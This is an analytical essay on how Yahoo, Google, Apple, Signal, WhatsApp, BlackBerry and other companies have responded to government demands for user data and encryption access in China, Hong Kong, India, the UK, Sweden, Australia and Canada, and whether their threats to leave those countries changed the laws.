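Human Rights Watch concluded in 2006 that a company probably can't avoid taking part in political repression once its user data sits on servers in China. Its first recommendation was to store the data somewhere else.

### The hearing and the settlement

In February 2006 Yahoo's general counsel, Michael Callahan, told Congress that the company had known nothing about the nature of the investigation when it handed over Shi's data. He did not know then that the order mentioned state secrets. He found out that October but did not correct his testimony, and in November 2007 he and Yang had to explain themselves at the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Yahoo! Inc.'s Provision of False Information to Congress* (2008).

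The committee's chairman, Tom Lantos, said that anyone doing business in China would recognise "state secrets" as a phrase officials use to build false cases against dissidents. Callahan answered that the law also covers military, economic and scientific information, so the phrase did not show that a case was political. Lantos had the stronger argument if companies are responsible for what they could easily have found out. A lawyer in Beijing could have found this out just by asking what kinds of people the security service prosecuted for leaking secrets by email.

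Under Yahoo's procedures, local subsidiaries handled police demands and didn't report the details to head office, so Callahan first heard of the case when newspapers covered the verdict in September 2005. Executives at head office could have closed the Chinese email service without risking arrest, but they never saw the orders that might have persuaded them to do so.

Callahan still thought Yahoo had been right to enter China. He said he couldn't ask employees there to risk their freedom by resisting an order, even if he considered the law too broad. Yang apologised to the prisoners' families at the hearing. He argued that Chinese people now knew far more about public health, corruption and the environment, and said the country had more than 150 million internet users and about 16 million bloggers. That was real progress, but most of those people would have come online without Yahoo, which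 was one foreign company among many Chinese ones.

*Inside the decades-long fight over Yahoo’s misdeeds in China* (Guo, 2023) reports that information from Yahoo also led to the arrest of Wang Xiaoning in 2002, after he used a Yahoo email group to call for an end to one-party rule. Police also used Yahoo's information to find Xu Wanping, who had signed online petitions in 2005 under a false name but with his Yahoo address. Wang received a ten-year sentence, and Xu served nine years.

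The families of Shi and Wang sued Yahoo in April 2007, but the company began to negotiate only after the hearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Yahoo to pay Chinese families*. It settled a week later. Guo puts the payments to the two families at $3.2 million. Yahoo also created a $17.3 million fund for people China had imprisoned for what they wrote online, and chose Harry Wu, a well-known former political prisoner, to run it.

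The fund did little for the people it was meant to help. Former prisoners who later sued said less than $650,000 of it, about 4 percent, went to online dissidents, while about $14 million benefited Wu and his foundation. Some of the defendants disputed these figures. Early on, Wu spent $1.5 million on a house in Washington for the foundation's office and museum. Yahoo had a representative on the fund's board, and emails show its executives were frustrated with the spending, but a lawyer for the former prisoners says the people involved feared bad publicity. Yahoo had also set aside $3.5 million to settle any future lawsuits by other imprisoned users. Slashdot's *Yahoo Will Give Millions To a Settlement Fund For Chinese Dissidents* reports that the case ended in 2025, more than twenty years after Wang's arrest, with a $5.425 million settlement, of which at least $3 million would go to a new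 fund.

China was a great financial success for Yahoo. In 2005 it transferred its Chinese business to Alibaba, a Chinese internet company, for a stake of about 40 percent, which was later worth tens of billions of dollars. The settlement and the fund cost a tiny fraction of that. Investors reacted to the scandal, and the share price fell 5 percent on the day of a congressional hearing, but a board that looked only at the money would probably have made the same choices again.

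Yahoo's Chinese users gained nothing from the deal. Yang told Congress that Yahoo no longer controlled Yahoo China's daily operations, and Lantos pointed out that Yahoo China would still hand over a dissident's records if police asked. As in Myanmar, the foreign owner had left decisions about customers in the country to a local company.

### Google from 2006 to 2010

Google expected its censored Chinese search engine, Google.cn, to increase people's access to information overall. In *Testimony of Google Inc*, Schrage (2006), Google's head of communications, told Congress that Chinese users could not reach the uncensored Google.com about 10 percent of the time, and that its pages took more than seven times as long to load as Baidu's. A local site would be fast, and Google expected filtering to affect fewer than 2 percent of searches. Schrage also said it would be "disingenuous" to deny that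 Google wanted to be in such a large market.

Google had already resisted Chinese pressure once, in the autumn of 2002, when people in China lost all access to Google.com. The company considered setting up in the country under Chinese rules but decided against it, and access largely returned within about two weeks. It is unclear why, and complaints from Chinese users may have mattered more than Google's refusal. This is still the closest any of these cases comes to the Chinese government giving way, and it happened when Google had no office or employees in the country.

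Unlike Yahoo, Google kept its email servers out of China, so the State Security Bureau would have had no Gmail servers there to search if it had brought Google an order like the one for Shi's account.

Storing email abroad didn't protect it from hackers. In January 2010 Google disclosed that a sophisticated attack from China had targeted it and more than twenty other American companies. Google believed that a main aim was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists and that the attackers had failed, according to the extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *A new approach to China*. The investigation also found that outsiders had been routinely reading the accounts of dozens of activists in China, the United States and Europe. They had probably tricked the activists into revealing their passwords or infected their computers, so moving the servers could not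 have stopped them.

Google announced that it would no longer censor its results. It explained in *A new approach to China* (March 2010) that the Chinese government had been "crystal clear" that self-censorship was not negotiable. It began redirecting visitors from Google.cn to an uncensored site in Hong Kong, but kept its researchers and a sales team in mainland China. It said that executives in the United States had made all the decisions and that its Chinese employees should not be held responsible. This statement was a simple way to protect staff, and it was believable because the employees in China couldn't reverse the decision.

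Google does not seem to have gained any influence over censorship from its four years in China. In the year before Google stopped filtering, China blocked Facebook, Twitter, YouTube, and Google's document and blogging services. Google had promised in 2006 to reconsider its approach if it couldn't achieve its aims, and it did.

Leaving did not give Chinese users an open search engine either. Google acknowledged at the time that the government could block its Hong Kong site whenever it liked. By 2018 most internet users in China couldn't reach Google's search, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google Plans to Launch Censored Search Engine in China, Leaked Documents Reveal* (2018). Google's search had been more open than its Chinese competitors, so this was a real loss, though probably a modest one for people who used search engines mainly to find local news, games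 and businesses.

### Google's plan to return

In August 2018 journalists revealed that Google was secretly building a censored search engine for China, called Dragonfly. Work had sped up after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met a senior Chinese official. According to The Intercept (2018), its blacklist included the Mandarin terms for "human rights", "student protest" and "Nobel Prize".

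Dragonfly would also have collected much more information about users than Google.cn had been designed to. According to an internal memo described by The Intercept, people would have had to sign in, and Google would have linked their searches to their phone numbers and stored their locations and the links they clicked on. Google would have kept this data in Taiwan, but according to the memo, employees of a Chinese partner company would have had "unilateral access" to it. Storing the data abroad would therefore not have kept it from the mainland police, who could have asked the partner for it.

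At the Yahoo hearing, Congressman David Wu asked whether doing business in China spreads democracy there or spreads authoritarian habits to American companies. Dragonfly suggests the second. In 2006 Google left out email to avoid holding personal data that Chinese officials could demand. Twelve years later it was designing a product that would have collected such data on every user. Lokman Tsui argued in The Intercept's *Google Dragonfly* that the project would put Google in a weak position and alienate its employees. When a company leaves over censorship and then asks to return, it shows the government how much it wants the market.

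Google gave up its Dragonfly project after protests from its own employees, human rights groups and American senators. Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019) records that Google vice president Karan Bhatia told the Senate in July 2019 that the company had "terminated" the project. BuzzFeed News' *A Google VP Told The US Senate The Company Has “Terminated* notes that he did not rule out other tools for China in future. People outside China could protest because employees had leaked the plans. A company with more loyal or more frightened staff might have launched the project before anyone could object.

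### Apple's data centres

Apple has stayed, and it has had more to lose than Google or Yahoo because it both makes and sells its phones in China. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, argued in 2017 that a company changes nothing by standing on the sidelines. That year China began to require companies to store Chinese users' personal information inside the country. Apple announced in January 2018 that it would move the iCloud data of customers whose chosen region was mainland China to a Chinese operator, Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, from 28 February. Guizhou's provincial government owns the company, according to China Digital Times.

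The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in Cryptography Engineering's *Apple in China* (2018) that security depended on who held the encryption keys. Apple used to keep them all in the United States, where American law governed any request for access. It tried to keep them out of China under the original deal, but moved them there less than a year later, according to AppleInsider's *Report details security compromises Apple has made to placate China*. Apple's sales and manufacturing gave it more influence in China than most foreign companies have, but it still gave way on the location of the keys, which mattered most to its customers' privacy.

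*A Hard Bargain for Apple in China* (Nicas, Zhong and Wakabayashi, 2021), a New York Times investigation of the arrangement, drew on internal Apple documents and interviews with 17 current and former employees. It found that Chinese state employees physically managed the computers and that Apple stored the encryption keys in the same data centres as the data they unlock. Apple had also dropped the encryption technology it used elsewhere because China would not allow it.

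Apple responded that it still controlled the keys and that its Chinese data centres had its "very latest and most sophisticated protections" (9to5Mac, 2021). Both accounts could be accurate. Apple may have decided who was allowed to use the keys, while people who worked for the state had daily physical access to the machines. How much that matters depends on how hard it is to extract the keys from the equipment, which outsiders can't check.

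The legal arrangement matters at least as much as the technical one. American law forbids American companies from giving data to Chinese law enforcement, according to The Hacker News (2021). But Apple gave legal ownership of its Chinese customers' data to GCBD, a Chinese company, so the police can request the data from GCBD instead. Amnesty International warned that GCBD would have to help in a criminal investigation and would have few, if any, ways to challenge a request.

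Apple said it had never given Chinese authorities the contents of an iCloud account before the move. Afterwards it did so in nine cases, covering an undisclosed number of accounts. This is unusually good evidence because it compares the same company in the same country before and after a single change. Nine cases is not many for a country of China's size, and some may have involved ordinary crimes. The count would also leave out any data that officials took from the data centres without Apple's knowledge. The figures end in 2021, so they don't cover any later use of the arrangement.

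Chinese customers kept a service they might otherwise have lost, and Apple gave them several weeks' notice of the move, so anyone who was worried could stop using iCloud before the end of February. If Apple had closed iCloud in China, many would probably have switched to Chinese storage services that had to obey the same laws. But Apple's presence doesn't seem to have made those laws any milder, and Fortune (2021) noted that Apple also removed apps that might displease regulators from its Chinese App Store.

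Apple protected people outside China by running its Chinese servers on a separate network with no route to its data centres elsewhere. Two Apple engineers said the aim was to stop a security breach from spreading. This arrangement is some evidence that a company can confine access to one country by building separate infrastructure there, though it left Chinese customers exposed.

### Hong Kong after the security law

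Companies in Hong Kong had a chance to refuse government requests for user data without leaving. After months of pro-democracy protests, Beijing imposed a national security law on the city on 30 June 2020. Within about a week, Facebook, WhatsApp, Google, Twitter, Signal, Zoom, Microsoft and Telegram said they would stop answering these requests, at least temporarily, according to *How Hong Kong’s new security law is already throttling its open Internet* (McGregor, 2020). Facebook promised a human rights assessment before resuming, CNN Business' *Hong Kong* (2020) reported.

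Between them, Facebook, Google, Twitter and Apple received requests for data on 1,399 users from the city's authorities in the year to June 2020, and they granted hundreds of these requests, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2021). It reported in May 2021 that the companies had stopped because of the new law. The pause may also have affected ordinary police work, since some of the earlier requests may have concerned credit card fraud or stolen devices.

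Most of these companies had fairly little to lose by refusing. Wang and Li (2020) noted in *TikTok quits Hong Kong as U.S. giants suspend processing data requests* that the mainland already blocked the main American social media platforms. Beijing therefore could not threaten to shut them out of that market. Apple, which had far more to lose there, said only that it was "assessing" the law and would wait for guidance from the American government. Apple may have been showing ordinary caution, but its response would also fit a company whose mainland business limited what it could refuse in Hong Kong.

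TikTok, which has a Chinese owner, announced that it would leave Hong Kong within days. Unlike the American companies, it could not publicly refuse requests under Beijing's new law without defying the government of its owner's home country. Leaving let it avoid both refusing and complying. People in Hong Kong lost the app but could still use its American competitors, so its departure probably hurt them less than Google's departure hurt people in the mainland.

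Hong Kong users were better off with companies that stayed and refused the authorities access to user data than with companies that left, at least while the refusal lasted. The refusal worked because, unlike Yahoo China in 2004, these companies kept their data abroad, had little mainland business at risk, and acted within days of each other, so the authorities could not easily single one out.

### AI companies that decline to serve China

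Some companies avoid demands for surveillance access by never entering China. The American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer ChatGPT or Claude there. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies outside China that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries it doesn't serve. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) called this the first public move of its kind by a major American AI company and reported that it could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

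Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that companies under Chinese control can be legally compelled to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate and whatever their employees prefer. TikTok's departure from Hong Kong fits this argument. But Anthropic also has concerns unrelated to surveillance. It fears that these companies could use its models in military projects or train competing models on Claude's outputs.

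The policy does little for the privacy of those customers' own users. Suppose a Chinese group owns a British company that summarises patients' medical notes with Claude. If Anthropic cuts the company off, the owner can't get Anthropic's technology through it, but the company still has the notes, and Chinese officials can still put pressure on the owner.

The ownership rule is also crude. A company that is 51 percent Chinese-owned loses access even if Beijing has never given it an order, while one that is 49 percent Chinese-owned may keep access even if its largest shareholder is Chinese. But a clear threshold is easy to apply, and Anthropic could hardly investigate how independent each customer's managers are.

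Anthropic's limits on AI services for Chinese-owned firms also serve its commercial and political aims. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly called for technological sanctions on China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). A rule that protects a company from competitors can still be justified, but it is harder to treat as a sacrifice made on principle.

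The absence of American chatbots has encouraged the growth of Chinese models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bans Chinese-owned entities* (2025). People in China who ask a chatbot about their health or politics therefore mostly share this information with companies that Chinese officials can order to hand over the conversations. Anthropic could not give them much more privacy by opening an office in Beijing, because it would receive the same orders. It could give them more by serving them from abroad, as Google did before 2006, but the government could slow or block the service, and Anthropic would have to give up its security objections.

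### How far China resembles other countries

These cases are few, and outsiders know much more about some companies than others. The public learned what Yahoo had done because a court named it, a privacy commissioner in Hong Kong investigated it and Congress could question its executives, but nobody can scrutinize Baidu in the same way. Foreign companies may look worse than Chinese ones because more of their conduct has come to light. Nobody knows how many more people would have gone to prison if Yahoo's users had all used Chinese email services from the start.

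The effects of companies' choices are also hard to separate from what the government was doing anyway. China tightened its control of the internet both while Google was there and after it left. Guo notes that by 2023, Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' freedoms, had ranked China's conditions for internet freedom the worst in the world for nine years in a row. Companies that stayed didn't prevent this. They may have privately talked officials out of even worse demands, but none of them has published evidence of it.

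The evidence on how storing data in China affects users is better than the evidence on whether companies gain influence by staying. Yahoo and Google faced the same government in the same years, but Yahoo had servers in China, and data from them was used as evidence against its users. Apple gave the Chinese government no iCloud contents before it moved the data to China, and provided contents in nine cases afterwards. The same pattern should hold in other countries, because police anywhere find it easier to get data from a company they can reach.

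China is a poor guide to how much influence a foreign company might have elsewhere. Baidu had already overtaken Google there by 2005, so people would still have a search engine if Google left. A government whose citizens rely almost entirely on foreign companies for search, messaging and file storage would have more to lose if those companies left.

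## Whether threatening to leave changes the law

A company may have more influence in a country that depends on it than foreign firms had in China. It can try to use that influence by threatening to leave if a law passes or an order stands. BlackBerry, WhatsApp and Signal have all made such threats, but none has left a country over an access demand, so the evidence is mostly threats and what governments did next.

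### When a threat should work

A company's threat to leave is believable if complying would cost it more than leaving. The threat works if losing the service would cost the government more than the access is worth. Often, only one of these conditions is met.

| | Company's cost of complying | Company's cost of leaving | Government's cost of losing the service | Value of access to the government |
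|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit messaging app | 50 | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| Large advertising company | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 3,000 |

The nonprofit runs one version of its app everywhere and has 2 percent of its users in this country. Weakening the app would drive away users and donors worldwide, so officials should believe that it would leave rather than comply. But few voters would notice if it left, and the government presses ahead with the law. Half the country uses the advertising company's services every day, so the government couldn't accept losing it, but the company earns too much here for anyone to believe that it would leave.

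If the nonprofit leaves, officials won't get any of its messages, so the 30 million value of access has to come from other companies that obey the same law and from people who switch to them. An order to a single company brings no such gain. If officials are sure the company would leave, they get nothing by insisting, and even a small loss should change their minds, unless they would be glad to see the service go.

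Officials are rarely sure whether a company would leave, though. Suppose they see a 10 percent chance that the advertising company would. Insisting then has an expected cost of 2,000 million (10 percent of 20,000) and an expected gain of 2,700 million (90 percent of 3,000), so they insist. At 15 percent, the cost is 3,000 million and the gain 2,550 million, so they give way. Even a threat that officials doubt can therefore work if the service matters enough.

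Nobody can measure these quantities well, and officials may value access highly. When Meta began encrypting some messages in 2023, it reported 6.9 million fewer suspected cases of online child exploitation to US watchdogs than the year before, according to the German broadcaster DW. A minister who blames encryption for that drop won't easily give up demanding access.

A company can also stay and refuse access, which leaves the government to decide whether to block it. The government can keep the law without enforcing it.

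### BlackBerry in the Gulf, India and Pakistan

Around 2010, BlackBerry phones were the standard device for business email. Large employers ran their own BlackBerry servers and held their own encryption keys. The Canadian manufacturer, then called Research In Motion, said it therefore could not read their messages. Ordinary customers had weaker protection because their messages went through the company's systems without a key that only the customer held.

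In August 2010 the telecoms regulator of the United Arab Emirates announced that it would suspend BlackBerry messaging, email and web browsing from 11 October, complaining that the data went straight abroad, outside its jurisdiction. Saudi Arabia ordered a ban on the messaging service the same month but soon let it continue. The Emirates called off their ban a few days before the deadline, saying that BlackBerry now complied with their rules. The company did not publish what it had agreed to.

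India also set shutdown deadlines in 2010 and extended them while the two sides negotiated. In early 2011 the company gave Indian authorities a way to access consumer messages but maintained that it could not open corporate email. India eventually accepted an interception arrangement that excluded the corporate service.

In these disputes the governments made the threats, and the company showed no wish to leave fast-growing markets. It gave way where complying did little harm to its business. Giving access to corporate email would have done far more harm, because banks and government departments around the world bought BlackBerrys for their security. Business customers in India therefore kept their protection, while ordinary customers, including any nurse who messaged a journalist, lost some of theirs.

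In July 2015 Pakistan's regulator told mobile operators to shut down BlackBerry's corporate service by the end of November, citing security. BlackBerry then announced that it would leave the country altogether, saying that Pakistan wanted to monitor all the service's traffic, including every email, and that the company would not agree to this anywhere. The government postponed the shutdown by a month, and on 31 December BlackBerry said that Pakistan had withdrawn the order and that the company would stay.

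BlackBerry's dispute with Pakistan is the clearest success for a threat to leave. Pakistan was a small market for BlackBerry, and complying would have damaged its business everywhere, so the threat was easy to believe. The order covered one product from one company, so Pakistan would have gained no access by driving BlackBerry out. But the public account comes mostly from BlackBerry, and the multinational firms and embassies that used the service may have complained in private. BlackBerry switched off the services behind its older phones in January 2022, so the dispute no longer affects users.

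### VPN providers and WhatsApp in India

India's 2022 data retention mandate for VPN providers led ExpressVPN, NordVPN, Surfshark and others to remove their physical servers from the country. According to Geist, they went on offering Indian internet addresses through servers in Singapore and the United Kingdom. A customer in Delhi could still appear to be in India while her traffic passed through a machine that Indian police couldn't seize. The government had told unwilling providers to leave, and it kept the rules.

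The threat was believable, since the companies carried it out, but the government lost very little because Indians kept their VPNs and only some rented servers left the country. A company that can move its equipment and still serve its customers can protect them well, but for the same reason it has hardly any leverage. The arrangement also depends on the government tolerating it. Around the start of 2025, Apple and Google removed several VPN apps from their Indian app stores after an order from the authorities.

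WhatsApp has much more to lose in India, its largest market, with more than 400 million users. India's Information Technology Rules of 2021 require large messaging services to be able to identify the first person in India to send a particular message, if a court or an authorised official orders it. The rule covers serious offences, including threats to public order, and does not require the company to hand over the content of other messages.

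Suppose a nurse sends a journalist a message about concealed deaths. He forwards it to colleagues, and it spreads to thousands of people. An officer with a copy could ask WhatsApp who sent it first, and so find the nurse. WhatsApp argues that it can't know in advance which message an officer will ask about, so it would have to keep a trace of every message. In May 2021 it went to the Delhi High Court to challenge the rule that allows such requests.

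At a hearing in April 2024, WhatsApp's lawyer told the judges that "if we are told to break encryption, then WhatsApp goes". The judges replied that privacy is not absolute and that the two sides would have to find a balance. They adjourned without deciding on the rule. That July, the government told parliament that neither WhatsApp nor Meta had told it of any plan to close the service in India.

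It is hard to know how seriously to take the lawyer's statement. Meta would lose its largest group of WhatsApp users by leaving, and the lawyer made the statement while arguing that the rule is incompatible with the product. But Indian families, shops and public offices rely on WhatsApp so heavily that even a small chance of losing it might make officials hesitate. Indian courts have also restrained officials without any threat to leave. In 2023 a court in the state of Tripura ordered WhatsApp to name the first sender of a forged resignation letter from the state's chief minister, and the state's High Court suspended the order. WhatsApp's users in India have kept their encryption, and the legal dispute was unresolved at the last hearing described here.

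### The UK Online Safety Act

In 2023 the British parliament was considering a clause that would let the regulator, Ofcom, order companies to use approved technology to find child abuse material, including in private messages. On an end-to-end encrypted service, this would probably mean scanning messages on the user's phone before encryption.

Robison reported that July that both Signal and WhatsApp would leave the country if the bill became law. WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, had put it a little differently, saying that WhatsApp would refuse to weaken its encryption and would accept being blocked, and that about 98 percent of its users lived outside the UK. Whittaker's condition was also narrower than the bill becoming law. She told a conference audience that Signal would not implement scanning if the government ordered it.

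Meta could credibly threaten to give up WhatsApp in Britain, because it could keep Facebook and Instagram there and because weakening the app would affect the 98 percent of users elsewhere. If it had done so, the government would have had to explain to most of the adult population why WhatsApp had stopped working. Signal was much smaller. Robison put it at 125 million downloads worldwide, against two billion users for WhatsApp, so WhatsApp's position probably worried ministers more.

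On 6 September 2023 a junior minister, Lord Parkinson, told the House of Lords that Ofcom could order scanning only where it was technically feasible and where the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. Newspapers reported this as a retreat, and Whittaker welcomed it. Ministers denied that anything had changed. The clause stayed in the bill, which became law that October, and both apps remained in the UK.

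More than three years later, Ofcom still has the power, now section 121 of the Act, but cannot yet use it in practice. The government must set accuracy standards before anyone can accredit a scanning tool, as Martin (2026) reported in November in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*. The standards came into force only in September 2026, and Ofcom has not announced an accredited tool.

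The safety rules that Ofcom finalised on 16 November leave out scanning on people's devices, because Ofcom says it has no power to regulate devices. For encrypted chats, platforms may judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description, or coded terms that a police report supports. The rules won't apply where they would "materially compromise the security" of a service, but high costs or the need to redesign a product won't be enough on their own to exempt a platform. The rules will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

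The companies' users kept their encryption, but the government can still challenge it later. The threat may have contributed to the delay, but it didn't remove the clause. The accuracy standards may matter more from now on, because once a tool meets them, Ofcom could issue a notice and the companies would have to decide whether to leave.

### Sweden's proposal for messaging apps

In November 2024 the Swedish justice ministry (Justitiedepartementet) published a draft law on data retention, *Datalagring och tillgång till elektronisk information*, which argued that the authorities' access to information must keep up with new technology and changing habits. It would have required messaging apps to store data and give the authorities access to it. In February 2025 Whittaker told the Swedish broadcaster SVT that Signal would leave Sweden rather than create weaknesses that others could exploit.

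Days earlier, the Swedish armed forces had adopted Signal for non-classified conversations, partly because they worried about eavesdropping on phone calls, according to the news site CyberInsider. They also objected to the draft, writing that companies could not comply without creating backdoors that third parties could use. The police and the security service supported it. Signal's departure would therefore have harmed the state as well as other users, which is unusual for a small app.

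TechRadar's *A dangerous approach* reported that more than 200 experts also wanted parliament to reject the law, which could have taken effect as early as March 2026. The Global Encryption Coalition's *Joint Letter on Swedish Data Storage and Access to Electronic Information Legislation* (2025) warned that companies would have to weaken their services or leave, and said that more than 40 percent of Swedish internet users benefited directly from end-to-end encrypted messaging. Signal's threat to leave attracted the attention, although the draft would also have applied to WhatsApp.

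Sweden did not have the law by the end of March 2026. In January, the Swedish prime minister's office had listed the bills that the government planned to submit during the rest of the parliamentary session (Statsrådsberedningen, 2026). The list did not include the retention bill or a reason for leaving it out. In May, Sweden amended its duty on communications providers to hand over certain customer data, but the duty still excludes messaging services that work independently of phone numbering, the legal category for apps like Signal and WhatsApp (Svensk författningssamling, *Lag om ändring i lagen (2022:482) om elektronisk kommunikation*, 2026).

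Swedes can therefore still use both apps unchanged, but the EU may revive the issue. In August, the Swedish digital rights blogger Henrik Alexandersson wrote that he expects a new EU proposal on data retention this winter (Alexandersson 2026, *Övervakningslagarna är farligare tillsammans än var för sig*). If the EU adopts one, Signal would have to threaten to leave 27 countries to have the same effect, and it would lose far more users by leaving.

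### Australia, and a demand aimed at phones

In a 2025 warning to Australia, Whittaker repeated that Signal would leave any market that forced it to give access, ChannelNews reported. She said a backdoor could make Australia a "gangrenous foot" that poisoned the whole network. Australia's security chief had asked companies to unlock messages, but there was no new bill for the threat to stop.

Since December 2018, Australian law has let the government order companies to build new capabilities, but not to introduce a systemic weakness. Signal said at the time that it could not put a backdoor in its app, and it kept serving Australians. The authorities may never have served Signal with an order, or may have decided that the law's limits rule one out. The orders are secret, so the public can't easily tell whether Whittaker's warning had any effect.

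In June 2026 Signal faced a British plan aimed mainly at Apple and Google. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, wanted the two companies to make phones and tablets detect and block nude images on children's devices, across cameras, messages and other apps. Adults would have to prove their age to switch the blocking off. The government gave the companies three months to act before it legislated, and mentioned fines and possible criminal liability for executives, according to TechSpot's *Signal attacks UK plan to scan devices for nude images* (2026).

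Signal published its objections on 8 June without threatening to leave. Whittaker made the threat in an interview that week, as Bloomberg's *Signal’s Whittaker threatens UK exit amid phone-screening plan* (2026) reported. On 9 September the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport still announced, in *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026), that Apple and Google had made progress but had not gone far enough, and that the government would introduce legislation as soon as it could. The plan had by then outlasted a change of prime minister, from Starmer to Andy Burnham. The government said that it might reconsider if the companies solved the problem themselves.

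Signal's threat to leave gave it little leverage over this demand, because the government needed Apple and Google to change their phones and needed nothing from Signal. Leaving wouldn't protect Signal's British users either, since a phone that scans the camera and every app would do so whether or not Signal was installed. The threat would matter more if the government pursued another idea in the September announcement, a requirement that apps used by children prevent them from seeing or sharing nudity, because Signal would then have to change its own product.

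### How the disputes turned out

| Case | Demand | Threat | Latest known outcome | What users have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlackBerry, Gulf states, 2010 | Compliance with local rules on data | Governments threatened bans | No bans after an undisclosed agreement | Service continued, perhaps with official access |
| BlackBerry, India, from 2010 | Access to messages | Government threatened a ban | Access to consumer messages only | Business users kept their protection |
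| BlackBerry, Pakistan, 2015 | Access to all corporate traffic | Company announced its exit | Government dropped the order | Corporate service stayed secure |
| VPN providers, India, 2022 | Five years of customer records | Companies removed their servers | Government kept the rule | VPNs run from abroad |
| WhatsApp, India, from 2021 | Tracing a message's first sender | WhatsApp said in court it would go | No ruling at the April 2024 hearing | Encryption unchanged |
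| Signal and WhatsApp, UK, 2023 | Possible scanning of private messages | Refuse, and leave or accept a block | Power in force, no accredited tool by November 2026 | Encryption unchanged |
| Signal, Sweden, 2025 | Data storage and access by apps | Leave | Bill missing from the January 2026 list | Encryption unchanged |
| Signal, Australia, 2025 | General pressure to unlock messages | Leave if forced | No public order | Encryption unchanged |
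| Signal, UK, 2026 | Nudity scanning on phones | Leave | Government preparing a law | No change yet |

### How much credit the threat deserves

Counting the rows where users kept their encryption would overstate how often threats work, because companies tend to threaten to leave over laws that many other people also oppose, and some of those laws would have stalled anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 out of 100 such bills would stall without a threat and 70 would stall with one. The threats would then account for only ten of the 70 stalled bills.

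In Sweden, for example, nobody outside the government can say whether the bill would have gone ahead without Signal's threat to leave. The armed forces' objection might have been enough on its own, since ministers find it hard to dismiss their own military on a question of security. The expected EU proposal could also have given the government a reason to wait. Signal's threat probably helped by turning a technical draft into national news.

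The EU's plan to scan messages for child abuse material raises the same difficulty. Whittaker's open letter to Germany appeared days before the German government said in October 2025 that it would not agree to the plan. TechRadar's *The vote on Chat Control has been postponed* gives Germany's opposition as the likely reason the plan failed to get a majority. Whittaker sensibly addressed the country whose vote mattered most, but Germany argued that monitoring chats must remain taboo, so it may have rejected the plan without her letter.

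In Britain in 2023, Apple and dozens of academic security researchers also objected to the scanning clause, and it was their technical argument that Lord Parkinson's statement answered. The researchers had said that the technology wasn't feasible and accurate, and he said that it had to be. Apple's own history supports the idea that criticism can work without a threat to leave a country. In 2021 it announced that it would check photos on customers' devices for known abuse images, and Martin notes that it shelved the plan in 2022 after critics objected.

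The case for crediting a threat is strongest when a government reverses a specific order soon afterwards, with no court ruling and little other opposition. Only Pakistan's case comes close to meeting these conditions. Evidence from inside governments would settle more cases, such as a memo estimating how many people would lose WhatsApp and a minister's note giving that as the reason to change the clause. British records from 2023 may eventually include similar evidence. Until then, threats seem to sometimes delay or soften a law, mostly when combined with other pressure, but they have a poor record of getting one repealed.

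### What a threat costs

A government may tell the company to go, as India told the VPN providers. The providers lost little because they had already worked out how to serve Indians from abroad. An operator or a company with hundreds of local employees would have to choose between a painful exit and backing down in public, which would make the next government it warned less likely to believe it.

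A company can also damage its credibility by describing its threat loosely. People who read in 2023 that Signal and WhatsApp would leave if the Online Safety Act passed could fairly conclude that both were bluffing, because it passed and they stayed. Bloomberg's report of the June 2026 threat mentioned the earlier one and noted that the bill had become law. Signal has a good answer, since Ofcom has never ordered it to scan anything, but it has to explain this each time. It could have avoided this by saying from the start that it would leave if ordered to scan.

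Signal's warnings remain untested after several rounds, the latest being its refusal to comply with Canada's lawful access bill, as described by Freedom of the Press Foundation. The warnings could still be true, because Signal has little revenue to lose in any one country and its users would have no reason to trust it if it complied. But a government that has heard the same warning in five places, and never seen it carried out, may underestimate the risk and issue an order it would have avoided if it had believed the company.

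Threats to leave also harm users. Suppose that 100,000 people in a country use Signal, and that headlines about its possible departure lead 5,000 of them to move their conversations to an app with weaker encryption. If Signal never leaves, those people have given up protection unnecessarily. A hospital or newsroom that was about to adopt Signal may also choose something else, to avoid training staff on an app that could disappear in a year. The people who depend on Signal most may be among the first to move, because they have the most reason to be careful.

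A company can reduce this harm by telling users what would happen. Signal waits for a government to block it, and even after a block people could keep trying to reach it, for instance through a proxy (a relay server outside the country), which its app already supports. A nurse who knows that Signal will keep working until her government blocks it has time to agree on another way to reach the journalist, but she may delete the app if she hears only that it is "leaving".

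Finally, a government that takes threats to leave seriously may respond by placing the duty on a company that can't easily leave. Britain aimed its 2026 plan at phone makers for its own reasons, but the effect is the same. Signal could give up the British market, while Apple and Google would lose billions by leaving, and the ministers negotiating with them seem never to have worried that they might.

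## Canada's lawful access bill of 2026

Several companies warned Canada's parliament in 2026 that Bill C-22, the Lawful Access Act, might make them leave the country. This is the clearest current case of such warnings in a democracy because committee transcripts record what some of the companies wanted changed. The House of Commons passed the bill in June. The Senate amended it and passed it on 3 December, so the House must now decide whether to accept the amendments.

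### What the bill requires

The public safety minister, Gary Anandasangaree, introduced the bill on 12 March, according to the Parliament of Canada's *C-22* (2026). Part 1 is meant to get police information faster. Without going to a judge, police could ask a telecommunications company whether it serves a particular account, and the company would have to answer within 24 hours. A judge could then order it to hand over subscriber details. Part 2 would create a separate law requiring providers to build the means of carrying out warrants, and most of the companies' objections concern this part. Part 2 revives a proposal from an earlier bill, C-2, as the law firm Fasken (2026) explains.

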